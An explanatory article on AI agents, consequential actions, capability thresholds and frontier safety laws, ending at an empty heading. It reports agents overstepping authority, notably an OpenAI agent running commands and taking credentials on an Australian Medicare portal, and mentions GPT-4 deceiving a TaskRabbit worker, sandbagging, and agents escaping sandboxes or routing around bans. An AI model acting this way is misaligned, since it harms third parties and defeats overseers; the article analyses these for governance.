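# Consequential actions by AI agents and the thresholds for dangerous capability

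## Agents, capabilities and the documents that set limits

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a given goal. Agents write and run software, send messages and make purchases, and some control laboratory instruments or other machinery. Many of their mistakes are easy to correct, but a break-in at another organisation's computers or a leak from a laboratory is harder to undo. Since 2023 the companies that build the most advanced models have published capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that, in their judgement, call for stronger protection. Developers and outside testers check whether new models have reached these thresholds, and rules in California and the European Union now call for such thresholds.

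### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. People disagree about what must be added to make it an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find no standard definition today. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the result. Anthropic's definition stresses control, with the model itself directing the process and deciding which tools to use. Lassiter and Bent prefer to describe degrees of "agenticness" along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. For questions of danger, it is enough to define an agent as a model with tools, memory and permissions that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal.

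Suppose an office worker asks a model to find an hour next week when four colleagues are free, book a room and send the invitation. On its own, the model can only reply with advice. To do the job it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that lets it call functions known as tools, keep notes and work in steps. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of tools, which here might be a calendar search, a room-booking system and a mail program.

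The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that specifies a calendar search, the four names and the dates. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. Thursday at three suits everyone, so the model writes a call to book the usual room, but the booking system returns an error because someone else has it. The worker gave no instructions for that case. The model writes a new call for a larger room one floor up, which succeeds, and then calls the mail program. Its next output contains no call, so the scaffold ends the loop and shows the worker a closing message. Every agent in use runs on some version of this cycle of observing and acting, however many steps the task takes. On long tasks, the scaffold's notes serve as a memory of earlier results.

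The last component is the agent's permissions. The scaffold runs its tools under an account, and the account's administrator decides what it can access. The agent in the example might be allowed to read colleagues' calendars but not change them, and to invite staff but nobody outside the firm. The calendar and mail systems enforce these limits outside the model, so they will reject any call the model writes that breaks them.

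### Capability, propensity and permission

Suppose an agent is asked to book a meeting room for Thursday and every room is taken. It could finish the task by cancelling somebody else's booking. The agent has the capability to do this if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Its propensity is how likely it is to try without being asked. It has permission if the booking system lets its account delete other people's reservations. An agent with both the capability and the permission may never cancel a booking, while another with a stronger propensity may try every week and fail because its account lacks permission.

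In the definition of capability, "tried" means only that the instructions, tools and settings all direct the system towards the task; it implies nothing about the model's inner life. Testers have to turn "reliably" into a number. Lassiter and Bent describe one test of tool use, MultiCAT-Bench, which counts a response as correct only if every tool and every argument matches the reference answer, or if the model rightly makes no call. The score is the share of tasks that pass. How high a score counts as reliable depends on the use. An assistant that books the wrong room one time in five is a nuisance, but even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying until one attempt works.

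A claim that a model can do something is also incomplete unless it specifies which model was tested and under what conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to identify the exact version of the model and its "operational context": how the tester accessed it, its settings, its tools, its limits on text or queries, and the hardware.

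Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice, because a test records only what a system did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes both in its definition of "sandbagging", the "ability and propensity" to perform differently in a test than under real conditions. A low score may therefore mean that the system cannot do the task, or that it can but did not. This is one reason testers work on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability.

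A model's permissions can change while the model itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model moving from sandboxed (sealed-off) environments during research to closely monitored use inside the company and then to release to customers, with access widening along the way. But a permission is only as strong as the software that enforces it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) includes in its list of dangerous abilities breaking out of the local environment through a software flaw or with the help of an engineer induced to assist. The booking system's refusal will stop an agent that knows nothing about hacking but is much less certain to stop a skilled one. The paper therefore advises developers to control and monitor a risky model's access to networks and tools.

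### The same model with and without tools

Suppose a person pastes a few hundred lines of server software into a model that has learned a great deal about programming errors but has no tools. The model answers that one function mishandles long inputs and might let an outsider take control of the machine. This answer is a guess that the model cannot check, and it affects no server unless a person acts on it.

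If the same model is connected, without retraining, to the internet and a tool that runs code, it can start its own copy of the server, send the long input, observe the crash, adjust the input and try again as many times as its budget allows. Once an attempt works on the copy, the model can send the same input over the internet to someone else's server.

OpenAI states its most serious finding to date conditionally. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, "with the right tools and access", the company's model Astra can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction.

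Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can fill in abilities that a model lacks. Even a chatbot with no tools could therefore be dangerous, for example if its advice helped a would-be poisoner get past the hard step. For this reason, OpenAI's framework covers both what a system might help someone do and what it might do on its own.

Tools also change after a test is over. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without tools, and testing again before a developer launches new tools for a released model. They add that a model may later use, as tools, other models that did not exist when it was tested, a difficulty that no test schedule removes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds keep improving.

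### Where dangerous-capability evaluation comes from

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The first such tests on well-known models came before any company had a policy that depended on them. Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain copies of themselves. ARC Evals was then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became METR. OpenAI and outside testers examined whether GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations and buy certain chemicals. In one test, ARC Evals had GPT-4 generate deceptive messages that reached a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs.

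In May 2023 Shevlane and twenty co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes, proposed that developers evaluate whether a new model is capable of extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to cause it. They wanted the results to guide decisions on training, release and security. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine groups of dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation.

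"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed a rule of thumb that shaped much of what followed. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. The first judgement therefore doesn't depend on the model's propensity to cause harm. This has a practical advantage, because the paper describes tests of propensity as likely to be the hardest to build. For example, a model may say that it has no objection to being shut down, but this is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. However, a finding of dangerous capability does not establish how likely the harm is.

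The programme excluded models that perform important tasks incompetently, because Shevlane and colleagues thought ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness suited that problem better. An agent that wipes a company's records by mistake may therefore do serious damage without having any dangerous capability in their sense. They also warned that an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability can miss one. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance significantly, so earlier tests would have underestimated it.

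Research teams soon widened the range of tests. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated audits of agents, lists, among others, Phuong and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini models in five risk areas in 2024, and Kinniment and colleagues, who tested whether agents could acquire resources and replicate. The paper criticizes this work for examining one capability at a time, in scenarios that researchers designed. In ordinary use, an agent combines its abilities and meets unplanned situations.

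Companies meanwhile began basing decisions on the tests. METR introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which it credited the earlier policies. It committed to rating its models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A scorecard would show each rating before and after safeguards, and the ratings would determine whether OpenAI could release a model or develop it further. To avoid underestimating the risks, the company planned to test versions tuned for each danger. It described its risk levels as speculative.

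At the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East, and Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Governments committed to less. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

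### The documents that now set limits

Developers' safety frameworks were the first documents to set limits and remain the most detailed. A safety framework is a developer's published policy, which usually sets capability thresholds and the response to each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so by METR's count at least eight of them had not published a framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

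These policies change often, so a rating means little unless the reader knows which version of the policy it was made under. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which has High and Critical levels, dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that OpenAI was still rating new models under its framework in November. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

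Two sets of public rules now exist alongside the companies' own. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes its thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the bloc's AI Act, commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities and, if they choose, its propensities as well. Both leave the drafting to the developer, and neither sets a common threshold that every developer must use, although the California act makes following the company's own framework a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise.

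OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in a single document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

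## What makes an agent's action consequential

The thresholds in a safety framework describe what a model can do. Harm also depends on what an agent does, and most agent actions, such as opening files, running searches and writing notes for later steps, don't matter to anyone. A consequential action is one whose effects reach beyond the agent's workspace and cause significant losses, are hard to reverse, or fall on people who did not agree to them. The workspace is the files, programs and notes set aside for the task. Losing all of it would destroy only the work in progress.

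### Five criteria

An agent that books a meeting room acts outside its workspace because it changes a calendar other people rely on, whereas sorting possible rooms in its own notes affects only the workspace. Work that stays in the workspace can still lead to harm. For example, an agent might calculate a drug dose for a hospital pharmacist and put the wrong figure in its report. The agent has not yet taken a consequential action, because it has changed only its own document and any harm to a patient would come through the pharmacist who relies on it. Such cases are a good reason to test what a model can help people do.

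An agent's action can affect the outside world without altering a record. If an agent copies a confidential file from another organisation's server, the file is unchanged, but the owner loses control over who holds the information.

Writers on agents mention reversibility more often than any other criterion for consequential action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys forty tests of agent safety and lists irreversibility first among the differences between agents and chatbots. It argues that a developer can filter a harmful sentence, but nobody can "unfilter" a deleted file, a sent email or a completed payment. This is too strong as a general claim, since a file may have a backup and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances, and often on how soon someone notices.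 *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Some actions do harm even though a single command can reverse them. If a bank's AI agent freezes a customer's account by mistake, a clerk can unfreeze it in seconds, but by then the customer's rent payment may have bounced. An assessment of an action should therefore consider whether anyone can repair its effects, and how much money or effort that would take.

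An action can also matter because it is large or because the agent repeats it. Repetition is easier to miss than size, because each action looks trivial on its own. If a shop's agent wrongly grants a five-dollar refund to 40,000 customers, the shop loses 200,000 dollars. Even a low error rate makes an error likely over enough actions. If each action goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that errs once in a thousand actions on average, the chance of at least one error in a thousand actions is about 63%. A single small action can also matter a great deal, as when an agent sends one patient's test result to the wrong address.

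A third party is someone who neither gave the agent its task nor agreed to bear the effects, such as a colleague whose reservation the agent cancels. Effects on third parties raise a different concern because the people affected cannot set the agent's limits, read its log or switch it off, and may not know that an agent was involved. But some harms fall only on the user, as with the plane ticket to Japan. If an agent lost its user's savings on a bad trade, it would be odd to call the loss inconsequential, since agreeing to delegate isn't the same as agreeing to lose the money.

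Finally, an agent may go beyond what anyone authorised. Authorisation comes from a person entitled to decide whether the agent should act, and it differs from permission, which the software grants. An agent that cancels a colleague's meeting because the booking system allows it has permission but not authorisation. Even a fully authorised action can do harm. If a manager orders an agent to delete the company's customer records and it deletes only those, the company loses them just as it would if the agent had deleted them by mistake.

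An agent's action is consequential if it affects something outside the agent's workspace and is costly, is irreversible or affects people who did not agree to it. The more of these last three features an action has, the more reason there is for a person to check it first. Authorisation mainly determines who agreed to the effects and who must answer for them, but it is a poor guide to how bad they are.

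### Three published accounts

In *From Recommender to Actor*, Rashid (2026) examines when a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. Rashid calls such an output a performative action and gives four criteria for it: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. Rashid's companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, explains these in everyday terms: the system must be able to change something beyond itself, and it must choose its own means instead of carrying out an exact order. The effects must be hard to reverse, and something that matters morally must be at stake, such as a person's rights or the public's trust. Rashid writes that a system that meets all four criteria holds "delegated executable authority".

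Autonomy is the doubtful item on this list. If two agents delete the same live database, one because its instructions contained the exact command and the other because it worked out that a deletion would free disk space, the company loses the same records either way. Read strictly, Rashid's account covers only the second deletion. The difference does matter for deciding who is responsible, which is Rashid's main concern, and the paper deals at length with how agents spread responsibility among users, developers and whoever connected the tools. As a test of whether an action is consequential, though, autonomy excludes too much. Moral salience includes too much, since nearly any email to another person could affect trust. The account also doesn't treat scale or authorisation as separate criteria.

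Shavit and colleagues define the "agenticness" of a system, meaning how far it can adapt its way to complex goals, in complex surroundings, with little direct supervision, but they do not define a consequential action. A system can score highly on agenticness while doing only harmless research. They come closer to a test for single actions in their advice on human approval, where they suggest that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. This test includes the probability of a mistake, which Rashid's criteria lack. A one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a million dollars to the wrong account is an expected loss of a thousand dollars, far more than a minute of a manager's time costs.

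*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a practical definition used at a global bank. The bank defines agentic AI as AI that pursues goals by independently working out and executing a sequence of actions that "invoke other systems and change their state". Ali and colleagues explain that these state-changing calls separate agents from chat assistants and make them riskier, because errors pass into records, workflows and later decisions.

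The definition also has a mathematical form. At step *t*, the agent's surroundings are in state *s*ₜ and the agent takes action *a*ₜ. The next state *s*ₜ₊₁ is drawn from a probability distribution *T*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which depends on both. This form appeals to engineers because they can inspect state by comparing the other system before and after a call.

A change of state is a poor measure of an action's importance. Many web servers log every page request, so even a harmless search changes the state of another system, while an agent that copies a confidential file may change little more than a log. Ali and colleagues sort an agent's actions into tool calls, messages to people or other agents, and text, and they associate changes of state with tool calls. But messages can also lead to important changes. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent could get around a ban on an action by emailing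 someone outside the company and persuading them to do it. The email itself changes only an inbox, and the recipient makes the important change later.

### Eight ordinary actions

To make the criteria easier to compare, the table below applies them to ordinary tasks that an agent does for a small biotechnology firm. "As asked" means that someone with the authority to give the instruction gave it.

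| Action | Reaches outside | Hard to reverse | Large or repeated | Falls on third parties | Exceeds authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a file in its task folder, as asked | No | No | No | No | No |
| Emails one customer a delivery date, as asked | Yes | Yes, once the customer reads it | No | Yes, but the customer wanted it | No |
| Deletes the live customer database instead of a test copy | Yes | Yes, unless there is a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
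| Pays a supplier's 300-dollar invoice, as asked | Yes | Partly: a refund needs the supplier's help | No | No: the supplier agreed | No |
| Publishes a code update that 5,000 other firms install automatically, as asked | Yes | Partly: a corrected version can follow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orders a short, harmless piece of DNA, as asked | Yes | Only after production starts | No | No | No |
| Opens a valve to empty a tank of clean water into a drain, as asked | Yes | The valve closes again, but the water is gone | No | No | No |
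| Queries an outside server through an interface its owner meant to keep closed | Yes | Yes, for anything confidential it reads | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the deletion meets every criterion, and only the file-reading meets none. The code update most clearly shows how authority and scale can conflict. The firm's own manager ordered it, so a check on authorisation alone would allow it, yet an error in it would affect thousands of companies that have no say. By contrast, the action involving the outside server is tiny but clearly unauthorised. It may leave every record unchanged, so the bank's test of changed state could miss it.

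The email is harder to reverse than the payment, although most managers would worry more about an agent that spends money. An email with a delivery date therefore counts as consequential by the definition above, even if very little depends on it. This is a drawback of a wide definition, but it is tolerable if the label means only that someone should be able to find out about the action and answer for it, not that a person must approve every such action.

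The DNA order scores almost the same as the invoice on all five criteria, because the criteria measure the transaction rather than the material ordered. If the agent ordered a dangerous sequence instead, most of the scores would stay the same until somebody used the material, and only a person or program that examined the sequence would notice the difference. The effects of the valve command also depend on details. If the tank held solvent and drained into a public sewer, the same command would affect third parties and the damage might be irreversible. A fixed list of risky verbs, such as "delete" or "pay", will therefore flag many harmless actions and miss some harmful ones.

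### Which actions need a person's approval

An approval rule puts this grading into practice by making the scaffold stop before certain tool calls, show the user the proposed action and wait for approval. Shavit and colleagues propose this for actions where even a small chance of error is too much. For lesser actions they suggest a ledger that the user can read afterwards, which slows the agent down less. They sensibly add that an action people can review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than one that needs approval first. They would prohibit a few actions altogether, probably including control of weapons.

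Other writers give similar lists. Li and colleagues treat irreversible actions taken without confirmation as an especially serious class of error, and name financial transactions, publishing content and changes to infrastructure. Rashid would require confirmation for some actions, send some to a more senior person and refuse others. At the biotechnology firm, such a rule would let the agent read files and record the routine email in a ledger without asking. The agent would have to ask before deleting the database, publishing the code or ordering DNA, and the rule would block the query to the closed server. Whether the agent would have to ask about the 300-dollar invoice depends on what the firm can afford to lose.

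Users rarely spell out all of this in advance, so Shavit and colleagues recommend defaults for cases the instructions do not cover. An agent should prefer the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, and it should assume that users would rather it did not spend their money. Either default might have stopped the agent from buying the ticket to Japan.

Older evidence suggests that agents make mistakes with tools often enough to make approval worthwhile. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a 2024 study in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. The models it tested are now well out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate of current agents.

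Requiring a user's approval can also fail. Users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and they have less time for each decision as the number of requests grows. At 200 requests a day and thirty seconds each, checking takes an hour and forty minutes, and many people would soon start approving without reading. Shavit and colleagues worry about this "rubber stamp" and ask whether a minimum review time would help, but they leave the question open.

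Where the rule is kept also matters. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the scaffold summarises earlier material to make room. If the rule is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the summary may leave it out. Li and colleagues warn that an instruction such as "confirm before acting" may be lost this way, and they refer to real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. A rule that the scaffold enforces in code isn't lost this way, but it can still fail if the agent finds an action with the same effect that nobody thought to list.

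### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website, that were closed to the public. No user was there to approve its actions. OpenAI was running an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme, but this website holds only aggregate figures. Individual claims are on separate systems.

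The fullest chronology comes from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back "a small test file on the server".

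The agent wrote to the server as well as reading from it. OpenAI disclosed more in its later public statement than in its email. According to the statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. In the email, OpenAI had reported no evidence that the model accessed credentials, so the two accounts conflict on that point. The later account is more believable because it followed more weeks of review and is less flattering to the company. Both times, OpenAI reported that it had found no access to individual patients' records, and in the email it added that it had found no sign of deleted data.

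Under the bank's definition, whether the case counts as consequential depends on the files the agent wrote. This is odd, because a small test file is probably the least important part of the episode. If the agent had taken the credentials without writing any files, Services Australia would have had almost as much to worry about.

The results on the other criteria are mixed. The portal's owner, a third party to OpenAI's research task, had to carry out a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The direct damage appears small. To reverse the action, an administrator can delete a stray file and replace credentials, but only after learning of the break-in. Services Australia received the email on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the event, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and its staff noticed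 it the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and promised to look into why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

At first, people disagreed about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the website's code directed visitors to an unauthenticated endpoint, a server address that requires no login. The agent might simply have followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense.

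OpenAI's statement came three days after that article and weakens the innocent reading. An open address explains how an agent could reach data without a password, but not why the agent ran commands on the server and retrieved credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company's models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". The two findings are compatible if permission is distinguished from authorisation. The server permitted the access, but nobody entitled to authorise it had done so. OpenAI had not intended the access either, since its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

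The same review found activity at three more agencies that is harder to classify. IT-Online reports that the material agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public, and that their attempts to get past access controls there failed. A crime-statistics tool in New South Wales sends credentials to every visitor's browser, and an OpenAI model used it to obtain configuration data and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key to a health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible. That depends on the agency's access policies, which an agent cannot infer from the server's response because the response looks the same whether the owner left the data accessible on purpose or by accident.

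### The crime-if-human test

California's frontier AI act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), compares the agent with a person. Conduct by a frontier model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" qualifies if it would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense, had a human committed it. A cyberattack qualifies without this comparison.

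The list has four crimes, so the shorthand people sometimes use, "anything that would be a crime if a human did it", is much too broad. The list omits vandalism and manslaughter, so an agent that carelessly opened a valve and killed a worker would probably not be covered. An agent that wiped a company's database would be covered only if that counted as a "cyberattack", a word that the act's list of definitions does not include.

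The comparison also lacks an equivalent for the human's state of mind. Taking someone else's money is theft only if the taker meant to, and an agent that pays the wrong account by mistake produces the same bank record as one that diverts the money on purpose. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts infer intent from conduct, impute it and sometimes treat a fiction as fact, because legal intent is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, not simply a description of someone's mental state. On this view, a court could look at how the agent behaved, such as whether it tried the proper route, was refused and then looked for another way to get the same money. The agent would still not be the defendant, since the paper attributes its conduct to the people or companies behind it. This approach makes the test workable, but it depends heavily on good logs of what the agent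 did.

"Meaningful" oversight is just as hard to define. A user who approves 200 requests a day without reading them is formally supervising the agent, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether that supervision is meaningful. A company could not safely assume that an approval button puts its agent outside the test.

Comparing the agent to a human thief does not help much in the Medicare portal case. The agent copied information and left the original in place, so "theft" is a doubtful description, and nobody has suggested extortion or violence. The argument that it carried out a cyberattack is stronger, but it raises the dispute over the open endpoint again, this time as a legal question.

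Even a clear answer would not bring the case under the act, because the crime-if-human test is only part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also requires that a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in property damage. The Medicare incident was far below both thresholds. It was still consequential, because a government agency that had not agreed to any of it had to investigate and repair what the agent did.

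A catastrophic action differs from other consequential actions in its size, but a small action can still be informative. The Medicare agent ran commands on someone else's server to get past an obstacle, which is evidence about its propensity to take such actions. It is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability, because the server didn't require a password.

The difference in size also affects disclosure. Under the California act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. That category covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a few other severe events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Nothing published about the Medicare case fits it. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review prompted by its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the month before. The company wrote to Services Australia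 29 days after that date.

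## What a capability threshold states

Capability thresholds let a developer add safeguards based on evidence of what a model could do, rather than waiting for a harmful incident, which would be too late. Each threshold is a sentence or two in a safety framework, and small differences in wording determine which models it covers.

### The parts of the sentence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its High level for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it lets a person do more than they could have done without the model. The baseline is what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

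The sentence has five parts, and changing any of them moves the line. In the table, a higher line means a model has to be more capable to reach it.

| Part | OpenAI's High level | A different wording | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A "novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Someone with no technical background | Higher, because the person needs more help |
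| To do what | Create a known threat | Create a new kind of threat | Higher |
| By how much | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" the result | Any measurable improvement | Lower |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Tools available today, including other AI models | Higher, and it keeps rising as those tools improve |
| With how much human involvement | A person does the work with the model's help | The model runs the equipment and nobody intervenes | Higher |

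Replacing the novice with an expert may lower the threshold, since an expert needs less help to finish the job. But if the expert can already make a known agent with 2021 tools, no model could provide help that counts toward the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level avoids this problem by covering experts who create new threats.

The amount of help is the vaguest part. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices succeed with the old tools and 8 in 100 succeed with the model. The model has raised the success rate by three percentage points, or 60% in relative terms, and it is unclear from the sentence whether either figure is "meaningful". The word "enables" could also mean that a typical novice must succeed, which would put the threshold far above 8 in 100.

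OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same sentence for the second of its three risk tiers and adds examples that help clarify it. Step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures still belong to Tier 1. In Tier 2, the help resembles direct conversation with a specialist and lets the user troubleshoot successfully. This standard is demanding, and many readers of the original sentence would probably have guessed that detailed instructions were enough to meet it.

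The sentence also leaves out how many people the threat could harm. A chemical that could poison ten people is a known chemical threat, but OpenAI is concerned with far larger events. The framework gives the scale separately, in its definition of severe harm.

### Ability compared with risk

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm instead of describing an ability. Two models with the same ability can fall on opposite sides of it, as a simple calculation shows. Let *n* be the number of people a year who try to use a model for a deadly attack, and *b* the share of them whom the safeguards fail to stop. Let *s* be the amount by which the model's help raises an attempt's chance of success, and *H* the number of deaths from a successful attack. The expected number of added deaths per year is then

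*E* = *n* × *b* × *s* × *H*.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. In this invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack with each model's help, which adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The first company runs the model on its own computers, with refusals and monitoring that stop 99% of the attempts, so *E* = 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 5. The second company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards. If nothing stops the attempts, *b* is 1 and *E* is 500.

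A capability threshold treats these models alike because their help is equally useful to anyone who gets it. A risk threshold of 100 expected deaths a year would allow the first and forbid the second. The averages also don't show how the harm would occur, since five expected deaths a year here means about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000.

Risk thresholds address what people care about, but developers still rely on capability thresholds because nobody knows *n*. A tester can at least examine a model's ability directly. If one person a year tries instead of ten, the second company's figure falls from 500 to 50 and its model passes. A company under commercial pressure could choose the convenient estimate, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

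In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

OpenAI's practice has some of this structure. Reaching a capability threshold triggers work on safeguards, and the company then judges how much risk remains with them in place. The Frontier Governance Framework considers the scale and probability of harm when it addresses this remaining risk, and it adds "appropriate safety margins". However, its passage on accepting risk gives no figure for how much is acceptable, so an outsider cannot repeat the judgement.

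### Limits on training compute

Some laws use a third kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's frontier AI act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

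A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but must build a model to test its abilities. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Amazon's description of its open-weight model Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. Only the active parameters count in the estimate, so such a model would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Its total size is little help in judging whether it crosses the threshold, and neither number measures what it can do.

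OpenAI gave another reason for caution in 2025, observing that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. Its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, regardless of any compute limit. It also covers smaller updates and distilled models (compact models trained to imitate larger ones) if their abilities increase unexpectedly. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the legal compute limits because its purpose is to comply with the laws that contain them.

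Compute limits work best for deciding which developers must run tests. Legislators have begun to use developers' revenue and spending for the same purpose. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

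### Five tests for tracking a danger

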